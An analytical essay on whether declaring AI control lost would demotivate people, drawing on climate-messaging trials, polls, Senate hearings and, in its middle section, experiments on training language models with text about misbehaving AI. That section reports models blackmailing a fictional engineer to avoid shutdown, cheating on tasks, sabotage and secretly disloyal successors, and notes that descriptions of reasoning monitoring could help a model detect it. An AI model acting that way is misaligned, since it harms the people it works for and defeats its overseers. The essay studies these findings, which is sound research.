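Climate campaigners have long argued about whether to frighten people. Some think the public will act only out of fear, and others think talk of catastrophe makes people despair. Psychologists have tested both ideas on tens of thousands of people. Their work comes closer than any other large body of experiments to showing what effect declaring that control of AI is already lost might have. Climate change, like AI, is a global danger that nobody can stop alone, and some people say it is already too late.

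However, climate change gets worse gradually, so partial success still helps. If the world misses its target of limiting warming to 1.5°C, stopping at 1.7°C is still better than reaching 2°C. Someone who accepts that it is too late to meet the target therefore still has a reason to keep working. Someone who accepts that control of AI is lost has less reason to, at least if the loss means extinction, so declaring it lost might discourage people more. People who worry about the climate can also fly less or eat less beef, and there is no obvious equivalent for AI.

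The public has also been hearing about climate change for decades, so one more article is unlikely to change many minds. Most people have thought much less about losing control of AI, so a message about it could affect them more, for better or worse. Effect sizes from climate experiments are therefore a poor guide to how strongly similar messages about AI would affect people.

### Concern, policy support and costly action

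People can worry about a danger without wanting the government to act, and they can support a policy without giving up time or money for it. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents either a factual climate report or an AI-written letter from the future, in some cases written as if by the parent's own child. The letters made parents more concerned for future generations but had no detectable effect on their support for climate policies or their donations to an environmental charity.

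Many researchers never measure action that requires sacrifice. *Communicating the health implications of global environmental change*, a review of messages about health and the environment, covers 24 studies that assessed behaviour. Only ten measured what people did, and the rest asked what they intended to do.

### Doom and gloom in 63 countries

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*. Another group read a "doom and gloom" text saying that people who mainly feared melting glaciers and rising seas were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible".

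The researchers then measured belief in climate change, support for policies such as carbon taxes, and willingness to share on social media a tip about eating less meat. Finally, participants could plant up to eight real trees by doing a dull task. For each tree, they had to search a page of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit.

The doom text raised willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any other treatment. Members of the team wrote in Scientific American that it had no effect on belief or policy support. That was the average result, but among people who already doubted climate change, the text seemed to reduce support for climate policies. It also seemed to reduce the number of trees people planted.

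The tree planting results are weaker evidence of despair than they look, though they might suggest that frightened people talk more and do less. None of the eleven treatments increased tree planting, and the ones that reduced it took the longest, so participants may have run out of patience. Writing a letter to a future generation and answering questions about a flier on working together also reduced it, and neither exercise was especially gloomy. Some of the negative effects remained after the researchers adjusted for time, but people who take longer over a survey may differ in other ways.

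Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that reminders of the danger may have made planting a few trees seem futile. If so, participants may have lost faith in tree planting but not in climate action generally. That wouldn't make them fatalists, since they could still believe that the problem can be solved, even if only by governments.

### Getting people to give time or money

It is hard to get people to give up money or effort with any short message, gloomy or not. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, 2026) tested the ten most-cited messages on 13,544 Americans, using a research plan the journal had accepted in advance. Six messages shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none increased donations to environmental causes.

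Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) had more success in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate advocacy*. They tested 17 treatments on 31,324 US residents, with a control group that watched a video about tying knots. The most consistently effective treatment told people that collective action had worked before and that taking part would make them happier. It raised an index of public advocacy, which included signing up for newsletters and promising to march, by 10 percentage points, and an index of political advocacy by 6 points.

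Some of these participants may have been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. In *A Megastudy of Behavioral Interventions to Catalyze Public, Political, and Financial Climate Advocacy*, Goldwert and Vlasceanu explain that the treatment began with a quiz about whether sharing videos, writing to officials, donating and marching help to fight climate change. People who doubted that sharing or donating would help read that they were wrong. The researchers then gave everyone the chance to do these things or promise to do them.

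Goldwert and colleagues also measured real behaviour. In the control group, 41% wrote a letter to a political representative, which the researchers delivered. A message that presented protecting the environment as patriotic raised the odds of writing by 27%, so about 47% wrote one. An appeal to keep America's landscapes pure raised donations by about 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 10, though the researchers supplied the money. According to ScienceUpFirst's *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, a similar appeal to purity also did well in Voelkel's trial, but it changed beliefs, not donations.

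Two weeks later, Goldwert and colleagues found no differences between the treatment and control groups. Only a quarter of the participants came back, so the researchers could easily have missed a lasting effect. Repeating a message may help. In *Mobilising climate action with moral appeals in a smartphone-based 8-week field experiment*, people who received moral arguments had a 34% higher rate of civic and political action, which included talking to others about climate change. They recorded at least one such action on 18 of the 56 days, compared with 16 in the control group.

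### Urgent advertisements

For *Tell don't ask* (2026), Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters worked with the British branch of the protest group Extinction Rebellion to advertise climate talks to more than 350,000 Facebook users in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff, randomly varying the wording and pictures. Urgent instructions led more people to click than polite invitations did, especially alongside pictures of climate damage such as flooding. Yet people in earlier focus groups had said they preferred the polite version, according to LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media to increase public engagement* (2026). This is another reason to be careful with studies that ask people which AI message they find most compelling.

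Vlasceanu, who also worked on the study of 17 treatments, told The Stanford Daily that she had long assumed you need to scare people into action, but that this doesn't work for collective action. The advertisement trial doesn't necessarily contradict her, because the two trials measured different things. Clicking on an advertisement takes a second, and many people who click never go to the talk. An urgent invitation also implies that there is still some point in going. The advertisement trial supports telling people what to do about a danger, but it didn't test telling them that nothing can be done.

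### Why fear needs a remedy

Fear appeals are messages that try to persuade people by frightening them. According to the extended parallel process model, a psychological theory of when these messages work, people first judge how serious the threat is, and ignore the message if the threat seems small. If it seems serious, they consider whether they can do anything about it.

How people respond to a frightening message depends on two beliefs. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025) calls them self-efficacy, the belief that you can do something, and response efficacy, the belief that doing it will help. A smoker may be sure that quitting would protect his lungs but doubt that he can quit. He may also be sure that he can take vitamins but doubt that they would protect him. People who hold both beliefs try to deal with the danger.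 People who lack either one try to deal with their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, deciding that the message is exaggerated or getting angry with whoever sent it.

A listener who takes a declaration of loss literally faces an enormous threat that no response can prevent. The theory therefore predicts that many people will avoid the subject or refuse to believe the declaration, rather than calmly resign themselves to it. Adding advice on adaptation to the declaration would at least give frightened people something useful to do.

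The theory fits health better than it fits climate change or AI. A smoker who quits protects himself, but one person's letter to a senator hardly changes the risk of a global catastrophe. To write such a letter, people usually also need collective efficacy, the belief that enough people acting together can succeed.

Several climate studies support the theory. Stantcheva and her co-authors surveyed 40,000 people in 20 countries and found that videos explaining how climate policies work increased support for them, while videos that only described the effects of climate change did not. *Outcome expectancies moderate the association between worry about climate change and personal energy-saving behaviors* found that the link between worrying and saving energy depends on whether people expect their savings to help. *The role of iconic places* (Waters, 2024) found that messages about collective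 efficacy affected both intentions and actual behaviour, largely through feelings of distress. Worry and distress may therefore be useful when people also think they can succeed together.

Other results fit less well. Sinclair and colleagues tested 17 treatments on 7,624 American adults. Information about the environmental benefits of various actions convinced people that the actions would help, but did not reliably motivate them to act. In the trial by Goldwert and colleagues, a message that combined threat with possible solutions did worse than the one that combined collective efficacy with happiness and friendship. The threatening message also dwelt on injustice, which may have affected the result, but combining fear with a remedy is clearly not always the most effective approach.

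Hope isn't a powerful alternative either. *Hopium or empowering hope?* (Geiger, Dwyer and Swim, 2023) combined the results of earlier studies and found that attempts to make people hopeful increased their engagement by only 0.08 standard deviations. If engagement follows a bell curve, the average person in the hopeful group would be more engaged than about 53% of the control group, compared with 50% if the attempts had no effect. People who were hopeful about taking action themselves tended to be more engaged, while those who were hopeful because they thought climate change wasn't a problem tended to be less engaged. A campaign that cheers people up without giving them anything to do could therefore make them complacent.

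Frightening messages may also lose their effect when repeated. *Communicating climate change and health to specific target groups* warns that people who repeatedly see alarming pictures of the future lose interest, stop taking in new information or become angry. This matters for AI because the most committed pessimists about it repeat their warnings for years, whereas most experiments test a message once.

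### Telling people it is too late

Most of the gloomy messages in these trials described terrible dangers without claiming that nobody could prevent them. Kloor's *Climate of Fear* describes an early experiment with American students that came a little closer to making that claim. Everyone read the same factual article, but half the copies ended with disastrous consequences and half with possible solutions. Students who read the disastrous ending became more sceptical about global warming, especially if they believed strongly that the world is just, according to Medical Xpress (2010). A follow-up experiment had only 45 participants, and the doom text in the 63-country trial did not reduce average belief. The effect may be limited to certain people or may have been a fluke.

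In another experiment, researchers did tell some people that it was too late. They showed 1,115 Americans a climate appeal with one of three endings: an optimistic one, a pessimistic one that allowed that people might still turn things round, or a fatalistic one. Participants then rated how far they agreed that their own actions influence climate change. The groups' average ratings did not differ significantly, and the experiment was large enough that it would probably have detected a difference of 0.2 points on the four-point scale. The pessimistic and fatalistic endings both stirred stronger emotions than the optimistic one.

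This is evidence against the idea that a single fatalistic message makes people feel powerless. But participants thought the fatalistic ending was only slightly more negative than the pessimistic one, so many may not have noticed or believed the claim that it was too late. The researchers also didn't measure whether anyone acted differently.

Messages about climate tipping points resemble warnings about a point of no return. In *Tipping points ahead?* (2022), people who read about either sudden or gradual climate change were willing to donate more than people who read nothing about the climate. But these messages usually warn of a loss rather than declare that it has already happened. For example, *Missing the (tipping) point* (Nadeau, 2024) used a text in Norway which said that warming above 1.5°C could trigger disasters "that cannot be undone".

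Some researchers are confident that saying it is too late does harm. Stuart (2025), in *I have no future*, argues that climate doomism produces despair, which undermines action, and that people can still limit warming. The claim that people can still limit warming is a good reason to correct doomists, whatever their effect on others. But it takes experiments to test whether doomism causes despair and undermines action, and the article is a commentary.

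*Psychological inoculation against climate doom* (O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden, 2026) offers some evidence from 521 British adults, who rated ordinary climate headlines and extreme "doom" headlines. The control group rated the doom headlines 4.4 out of 7 for manipulativeness and the ordinary ones 3.3. For each extra point of manipulativeness people gave the doom headlines, their intention to help the environment was 0.13 points lower on a five-point scale. The researchers conclude that climate communicators should reconsider using doom to mobilise people.

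That conclusion goes further than the data. Everyone saw both kinds of headline, so the experiment can't show that the doom headlines reduced anyone's intentions. People who distrust climate news may find such headlines manipulative and also have little interest in helping the environment. The conclusion also fits poorly with the results for participants who first watched a short video warning them about emotional manipulation. They gave the doom headlines 5.3. If feeling manipulated discourages people, this group's intentions should have been about 0.12 points lower than the control group's, but they were slightly higher.

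*Wired to fail?* (2026) describes an experiment on a different fatalistic claim, that evolution has left people unable to respond to distant, abstract threats. One group reads this explanation, another reads about successful climate campaigns, and a third reads something unrelated. The researchers then measure fatalism and belief in collective action. A similar experiment on AI could test how people respond to reading that competition between companies makes a slowdown impossible.

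### What this means for declaring control of AI lost

Campaigners who hope to shock the public by declaring that control of AI is lost will probably get more attention than action. No large climate trial has shown people becoming paralysed by messages of doom, so critics can't yet say that such a declaration would paralyse the public. Neither side can assume that a text about terrible dangers has the same effect as a credible announcement that nobody can prevent them.

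The effect on sharing could matter more for AI than for climate change, because a widely shared declaration could make AI developers trust each other less even if most readers don't believe it. But participants in the 63-country trial agreed to share a tip about eating less meat, not the doom text itself. Fear may have made them more willing to pass on useful advice, which would be much less worrying than a greater willingness to spread doom.

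The trials also tested the general public, so they can't show whether constant talk of failure discourages AI safety researchers, as one researcher told Ladish it does.

None of these trials offered people a choice between prevention and adaptation. A climate experiment could offer that choice by letting participants divide a donation between cutting emissions and building flood defences.

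## Experiments on language models: do predictions of AI takeover teach AI to misbehave?

A prediction of AI takeover could also come true by influencing AI models, even if every human reader ignored it. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of public text, including forum posts, news articles and science fiction about AI turning against people. A model that has learned to predict such text might behave like the AI it describes when told that it is an AI.

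Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, drew attention to this possibility in March 2025 in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, posted under the name TurnTrout. Misalignment here means that an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Unlike the rumour in Merton's bank run, which changes what depositors do, the prediction in this case changes the AI system itself. Turner wanted developers to test the idea and act quickly if it proved right. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes him calling the idea "pretty hypothetical".

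Much of the disagreement is about how long the effect would last. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection. Developers then turn it into a useful assistant through post-training, showing it good answers and rewarding it for producing more of them. Post-training might erase whatever the model learned from stories about killer robots.

AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment, which suggested that AI can learn to misbehave from text saying that it does. Researchers trained one copy of Claude on invented documents saying that Claude often cheats to get a high score, and another on documents saying that it never does. The first copy cheated more on a difficult task, but even simple post-training removed most of the difference. AI Futures Project also wrote *AI 2027*,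 a widely read scenario about losing control of AI, and some readers had told the group that such scenarios could cause the misalignment they describe.

### Changing what a model reads about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch and varied only the text about AI in their training data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, so it was far smaller than the leading commercial models. Each was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

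The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most mentions of AI filtered out. They trained others on ordinary text plus invented articles, research papers and film plots in which an AI system has a chance to misbehave. The system misbehaves in some of these documents and refuses in others. The invented documents made up about 1% of the training text when the researchers added them throughout training. In other versions, the researchers added them only during the last tenth or so.

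The test had 4,174 scenarios, each with a good option and a bad one. In one based on *AI 2027*, an AI system designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the system's own. A model that guessed at random would choose the bad option half the time. The table shows how often the models chose it in the 2,671 scenarios that the invented documents were based on.

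| What the model read | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 41% |
| Web text with AI removed | 31% | 31% |
| Bad AI behaviour added throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Bad AI behaviour added late | 67% | 47% |
| Good AI behaviour added throughout | 9% | 12% |
| Good AI behaviour added late | 6% | 20% |

The drop from 45% to 31% when text about AI was filtered out fits Turner's idea, but the experiment can't show that removing the gloomy text caused the drop. The filter removed anything that mentioned OpenAI or large language models, as well as stories about murderous robots, and it flagged more than 9% of the pretraining text.

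Adding examples of bad behaviour throughout training raised the rate only slightly, from 45% to 51%, which is about what guessing would produce. It made no difference on the other 1,503 scenarios, which came from a textbook. Adding the examples late in training raised the rate to 67% on the original scenarios and from 40% to 60% on the textbook ones. Examples of good behaviour had an even larger effect. Training text about AI can therefore change a model's answers, at least when the model is small and the text is plentiful or comes late.

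### Whether the effect survives later training

Tice and colleagues then gave every model the same post-training, with more than two million example conversations. The model given text about bad behaviour late in training still chose the bad option more often than the ordinary model. But the model given such text throughout training now chose the bad option much less often, even though it had been given about ten times as much of this text.

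The researchers suggest that exposing a model to a lot of bad behaviour early in training may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. If so, a lot of gloomy writing about AI could even make models safer. They admit they have no clear explanation, though, and they could do only one training run for each condition, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI repeated part of the experiment on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its 2025 reasoning models. Researchers trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of the documents about bad behaviour and another on the same amount about good behaviour. A third copy got neither set. They then trained all three on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

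On Tice and colleagues' scenarios, the copies ranked in the expected order, with smaller gaps. The gaps mostly disappeared on more realistic tests, which included conversations that tend to elicit deception and coding tasks so difficult that a model could pass only by cheating. The copy trained on text about bad behaviour did better than the one trained on text about good behaviour on a test of concern for human well-being, but worse on a test involving blackmail. In the chat tests, both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that training on any text about AI safety may make the subject more prominent for a model, whether the AI in the text behaves well or badly.

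OpenAI's experiment is the best evidence that the effect fades, because it used a stronger model and a training process closer to a commercial one. It isn't conclusive, since 340 million tokens may have been too few and the researchers added them only after pretraining.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily later training can override earlier training. The experiments used models with up to 110 billion parameters and an invented world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. One model was first trained on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow a charter that shares work fairly and ignores price. It was then trained on 8,192 examples in which the crew required by the charter was also the cheapest. When the charter and the lowest price later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. That figure fell to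 13% when the researchers changed just 164 of the examples to favour the cheaper crew over the charter. The model's answers still described the charter correctly and expressed a preference for following rules over making a profit.

Baines and colleagues present this result as bad news for developers who hope to make AI trustworthy by training it on uplifting documents. The result also suggests that gloomy documents have little effect on a model if post-training pushes the other way. Post-training that accidentally rewards cheating could teach a model to cheat regardless of which documents it was trained on earlier.

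### Stories about AI behaving well

In 2025, Anthropic reported that AI models from several companies, including its own Claude 4, sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that Claude did this because its safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats and hadn't prepared it to act on its own with tools. They think the model treated the test's instructions as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining. Claude misbehaved more in a similar test when the AI in the scenario had a different name, which fits this explanation.

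This matters for AI Futures Project's main argument that post-training shapes a model's values much more than pretraining does. That may be true in everyday conversations but not in situations that post-training never covered, and an opportunity to escape human control could well be one of them.

The researchers trained Claude on 14 million tokens of stories in which AI characters behave well. None of the stories was about blackmail, yet Claude misbehaved significantly less in the tests. Training on a larger collection that combined stories with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment on a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the documents about principles lasted through further training by trial and error.

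Training Claude on conversations in which it advised people on ethical dilemmas was more efficient than training it on stories. Just 3 million tokens of these conversations cut its average rate of misbehaviour from 22% to about zero across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Kutasov and colleagues caution that their tests cover a limited range of situations and that these methods can't replace good training by trial and error.

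Anthropic's researchers think Claude most likely learned from science fiction to expect AI to behave badly. According to The Next Web (2026), they blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The experiments don't establish this, because the researchers added good stories without removing the bad ones, and good stories could improve a model's behaviour whatever had caused the problem. Models that chose blackmail often produced a simpler explanation, that they couldn't achieve their assigned goal if someone shut them down. A model could reach that conclusion without any text about rogue AI in its training data.

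Tice and colleagues trained a model on public-domain novels rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. These novels helped much less than documents about AI systems facing dangerous choices. The model may have been too small to apply the lesson, or too much of the novels' text may have been plot and scenery.

### How much one declaration could matter

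A 2,000-word essay is about 2,700 tokens. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens, the equivalent of about two million such essays, to the model versions that had the documents throughout training. A single essay would have made up about one part in 200 million of their models' training text, and commercial models are trained on far more.

A famous declaration would also lead other people to write about it, but even 10,000 articles of the same length would add only 27 million tokens, about a two-hundredth of what the researchers added. Only a lasting change in how people write about AI would add close to the amounts in these experiments.

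Ordinary writing may also have less effect than text made for an experiment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that further training on human-written web documents did not lead two of Google's Gemma models to give coherent but misaligned answers. Training on invented questions and answers based on the same documents did, and up to about 10% of one model's answers were misaligned. The form of a text can matter as much as its subject, and a gloomy essay is more like a web document than a set of questions and answers.

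The documents used in the experiments also differ from a declaration that control is lost, because they show AI systems choosing to deceive people or seize power. Someone who makes that declaration may mainly be describing human failures, such as weak laws or reckless companies, and such descriptions contain little about how an AI system should act. "Superintelligent AI will kill everyone" is closer to the text in the experiments. None of the experiments compared stories in which people regain control with stories in which it is too late.

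Writing about a particular model may carry more risk than writing about AI in general. One expert who spoke to AI Futures Project worried more about research papers that describe a named model misbehaving, because a later model might identify with that model. On that view, a company's own safety reports could influence later models more than a pessimist's essay would.

### Cleaning the data or keeping quiet

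Developers can filter text about AI misbehaving out of training data or add examples of AI behaving well. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, adding good examples worked much better than filtering, and doing both helped little more after post-training. Adding the examples lowered average scores on general ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

Many of the good examples describe an AI system that considers a harmful action and decides against it. A model trained without any text about such dangers would not learn this, and it would also be less useful to AI safety researchers. Tice and colleagues still see a case for filtering out some material, such as detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model detect the monitoring.

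The other proposed remedy is for pessimists to stop publishing their fears. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, commented on Turner's post that people must be able to discuss openly how AI could go wrong, and that developers should change the training of AI instead. Turner agreed and added a note saying so. He doubted that self-censorship would make any difference among the trillions of other tokens in the training data. But he did not rule out that public discussion does harm if the effect proves strong and developers do nothing about it.

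Even then, silence about AI takeover would be a poor remedy. A few companies choose their models' training data, and they can filter or add to it without anyone else's cooperation. Persuading every worried writer in the world to keep quiet would be much harder, and a century of science fiction would remain. AI Futures Project compares relying on silence to locking ourselves in a self-driving car that picks its destination from the sum of all human writing, then begging people never to mention Death Valley. Silence would also deprive officials and the public of honest warnings, including warnings about self-fulfilling misalignment.

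## Surveys and hearings: belief that AI is inevitable and support for restraint

If fatalism makes people give up, those who think nobody can stop AI should be less willing to support restraining it. Opinion polls can show whether this is true of the public, and hearing transcripts show how politicians connect belief in inevitability with support for restraint.

### What people say about speed and control

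Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. When the polling centre AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Other American polls that year had similar results: about 60% of registered voters in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 63% of adults in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and 71% in a May poll by YouGov (2026).

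These answers don't show fatalism, because people who say AI is moving too fast usually think it could be slowed. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults also said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, which they would be unlikely to say if they were sure that control was already lost.

Answers about losing control depend heavily on the wording. Between 30 July and 4 August 2025, the polling company Verasight asked 1,509 American adults how concerned they were about various AI issues. *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* reports that 85% were concerned about "loss of human oversight in AI use". *People worry AI could dominate humans* reports, from the same survey, that 69% were concerned about "AI dominating humans".

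For *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. One forum post says the survey shows concern about loss of control falling from 67% to 36%. But Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic, write that concern has held steady at around 60% in various polls, including Seismic's. The reported fall is not good evidence that people are becoming less worried, because Seismic did its fieldwork in June 2025 and a single survey can't measure a fall without an earlier one to compare it with.

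None of these polls included a question about whether it is too late to stop AI. In the poll reported in Live Science's *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'*, 46% of the 1,787 readers who answered wanted to stop AI development now, and 30% wanted to delay it until there were proper safeguards. According to the article's headline, readers think it is too late, but that claim came from the comments, where one reader was thankful to be too old to see the catastrophe. People who choose to answer an online poll are a poor guide to public opinion, and those who also comment are probably a worse one.

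Few people seem to give fatalism as their reason for opposing action. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorted the reasons Americans gave for disagreeing that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The most common were that other problems mattered more (36%), that AI would not cause extinction (23%) and that AI was not yet a threat (22%). "Too late" was not among the themes listed, even though the list included one that only two people had mentioned. One person wrote that whatever AI becomes is inevitable, but the researchers quoted this among the comments about AI's benefits. Fatalists may have been more common among people who agreed with the statement, whose comments the researchers didn't formally analyse.

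### Expecting superhuman AI and wanting a pause

The Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, has come closest to polling people about inevitability. Its *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The survey described superhuman AI as far exceeding the best human performance on virtually all mental tasks. About whether it would be built, 67% of respondents thought someone would develop it, and 23% thought technical limits or governments would prevent it.

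Many of the people who expected superhuman AI still wanted to restrain it. According to the institute's article *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% supported an immediate pause in advanced AI development until the technology is proven safe, and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development. The 67% who expected superhuman AI and the 64% who wanted a pause add up to 131%, so at least 31% of adults must have been in both groups. That is nearly half of those who expected superhuman AI, and the true share could be much higher.

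The differences between groups are also evidence against the idea that expecting superhuman AI makes people accept it. Among people who scored high on a test of what AI can already do, 77% expected superhuman AI, compared with 54% of low scorers, yet the high scorers were more likely to support strong regulation. People who rated their own AI knowledge as advanced or expert were unusually likely to think superhuman AI would be prevented (36%), and 46% of them supported unrestricted development. These groups differ in many other ways, so the figures don't show that expecting superhuman AI makes people want more regulation.

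The survey has other weaknesses. Before answering, participants read that several companies were trying to build superhuman AI, which may have made it seem more certain. Expecting superhuman AI is also a weaker belief than thinking nobody could prevent it. And supporting a pause in a survey takes no effort, so a fatalist could do so without acting to bring one about. The Social Change Lab trial did measure action, and fatalism didn't predict it.

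### Doubts about regulators

Americans are more pessimistic about whether their government can regulate AI well. In the Fox News poll, 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to do so, little changed since 2023. In Axios' *Americans are using and worrying about AI more than ever, survey finds* (2025), 42% trusted federal agencies to ensure AI is developed with proper guardrails, fewer than trusted technology companies (50%) or independent experts (55%). Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 39% of adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither major party to handle AI well.

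Yet more than two-thirds of American voters in a 2026 poll, reported by Common Dreams, agreed with a proposal in Congress to pause AI development until guardrails are in place and to ban superintelligence. Unless the polls reached very different voters, many people must support government action while doubting that the government can do the job. They might drop their support if they decided that no government could do it, but these polls don't distinguish that belief from a low opinion of the present government.

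### What senators heard

Politicians' beliefs about inevitability may matter more than the public's, because politicians decide which laws get written. In 2023 and 2024, a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held six hearings on overseeing AI. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed about 15 hours of testimony from these hearings.

Leach first sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented. She then picked out statements, most about three lines long, grouped them into broad themes, and took notes on the ideas about AI that speakers shared. She looked especially for familiar ideas about technological progress and for descriptions of the public interest that suit the industry. Three themes stood out: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies are building it in line with American values.

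William Dally, chief scientist at the chipmaker Nvidia, said at the third hearing that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". He argued that anyone can obtain the algorithms and send software around the world. At the second hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, mentioned experts who wanted to pause AI development and said, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the situation to a gold rush with no rules and few people to enforce the law. Two of the three witnesses that day, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

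Leach concludes that believing AI was inevitable led Blumenthal to rule out laws that would slow or meaningfully shape it, but Blumenthal's words show only that he thought a pause was infeasible. He complained about a gold rush without law enforcers, so he probably wanted some regulation. Less than two months later, he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed that companies developing the most advanced AI should need a licence. Giving up on a pause may therefore have moved him towards milder regulation rather than no regulation.

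The transcripts also don't show that senators got the idea from industry. Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle", months before Dally used the same image. Leach describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but she lists only eight of the 21 as industry representatives alone, and three more as combining industry with academic or ethics research.

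Her stronger point is that the industry contradicted itself. Its representatives described AI as unstoppable, but also as so fragile that strict rules would stifle it. In Hirschman's terms, they argued both that regulation would be futile and that it would jeopardize innovation.

Leach coded the statements herself, and someone else might have grouped them differently. She gives examples of each theme but no counts, so readers can't tell how often senators called AI inevitable or how often they disagreed. The study shows that Blumenthal, a powerful senator, connected inevitability with the failure of a pause, but it can't show that this reasoning changed anyone's vote. He may have doubted that a pause would happen because he knew his colleagues already opposed it, in which case his remarks didn't create that opposition. To find out whether the testimony mattered, researchers could test whether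 senators who attended the hearings changed what they said and proposed more than similar senators who didn't attend.

### Fatalism about climate change in 48 countries

Climate researchers have asked about fatalism more directly. Mayer and Smith (2019), in *Unstoppable climate change?*, used two international surveys covering more than 50,000 people in 48 countries. They found that people who think climate change is unstoppable are less willing to change their behaviour or pay to address it.

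The samples are large enough that this is unlikely to be a fluke, but the effect may still be small. Suppose a survey questions 25,000 people, a tenth of them fatalists, and about half of all participants are willing to pay. A gap of only about two percentage points between fatalists and everyone else would then be statistically significant, but it would hardly matter to a campaign, whereas a gap of 20 points would. People may also overstate what they would pay, and fatalists may be franker about their unwillingness.

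The finding suggests that fatalism about AI may also go with less action. But fatalism may affect daily habits more than votes. Someone who thinks it is too late to limit climate change might stop cycling to work and still vote for a carbon tax, and AI has few equivalents of greener daily habits.

### Which came first?

If a survey finds that people who think AI is unstoppable are less likely to support a pause, fatalism may have reduced their support. Or they may have opposed a pause all along, perhaps because they enjoy using AI or work for a company that sells it, and find it more comfortable to say a pause is impossible than to say they don't want one.

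Distrust of institutions could also produce both fatalism and low support for a pause. Suppose half the population distrusts institutions, and in that half 40% are fatalists and 40% support a pause. In the trusting half, 10% are fatalists and 70% support a pause. Within each half, fatalists and non-fatalists are equally likely to support one. Across the whole population, 46% of fatalists support a pause, compared with 58% of everyone else, a gap of 12 points even though fatalism has no effect on support.

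If researchers could measure trust perfectly, this gap would disappear when they compared people with the same level of trust. But a survey may measure trust with only one or two crude questions, so part of the gap would probably remain and look like an effect of fatalism.

In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analysed a June 2023 survey of 1,506 people in Germany. The survey asked respondents, among other things, whether they feared that AI would become uncontrollable and whether there should be legal requirements for AI. The researchers built a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which answers help to predict others. Support for legal requirements depended strongly on people's politics and on whether they thought the European Union's AI rules were adequate.

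The arrows may not show causes, because the researchers decided some of their directions in advance, for example by ruling out arrows from opinions about AI to voting intentions. The data often can't show which direction is right. If A is fearing that AI will become uncontrollable and B is supporting legal requirements, then P(A) × P(B given A) equals P(B) × P(A given B), so with only these two answers, an arrow from fear to support fits the survey exactly as well as one from support to fear.

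### How to find out

*Habit Discontinuity, Self-Activation, and the Diminishing Influence of Context Change* uses a British survey that asks people whether they believe that "Climate change is beyond control—it's too late to do anything about it". The study combines the answers with eight others, including one about paying more for environmentally friendly products, into a single score for environmental attitudes. Because the score mixes fatalism with willingness to act, it can't show whether one affects the other. A survey about AI should measure the two separately, with different questions for whether control is already lost, whether anyone could stop AI development, and whether stricter laws would work.

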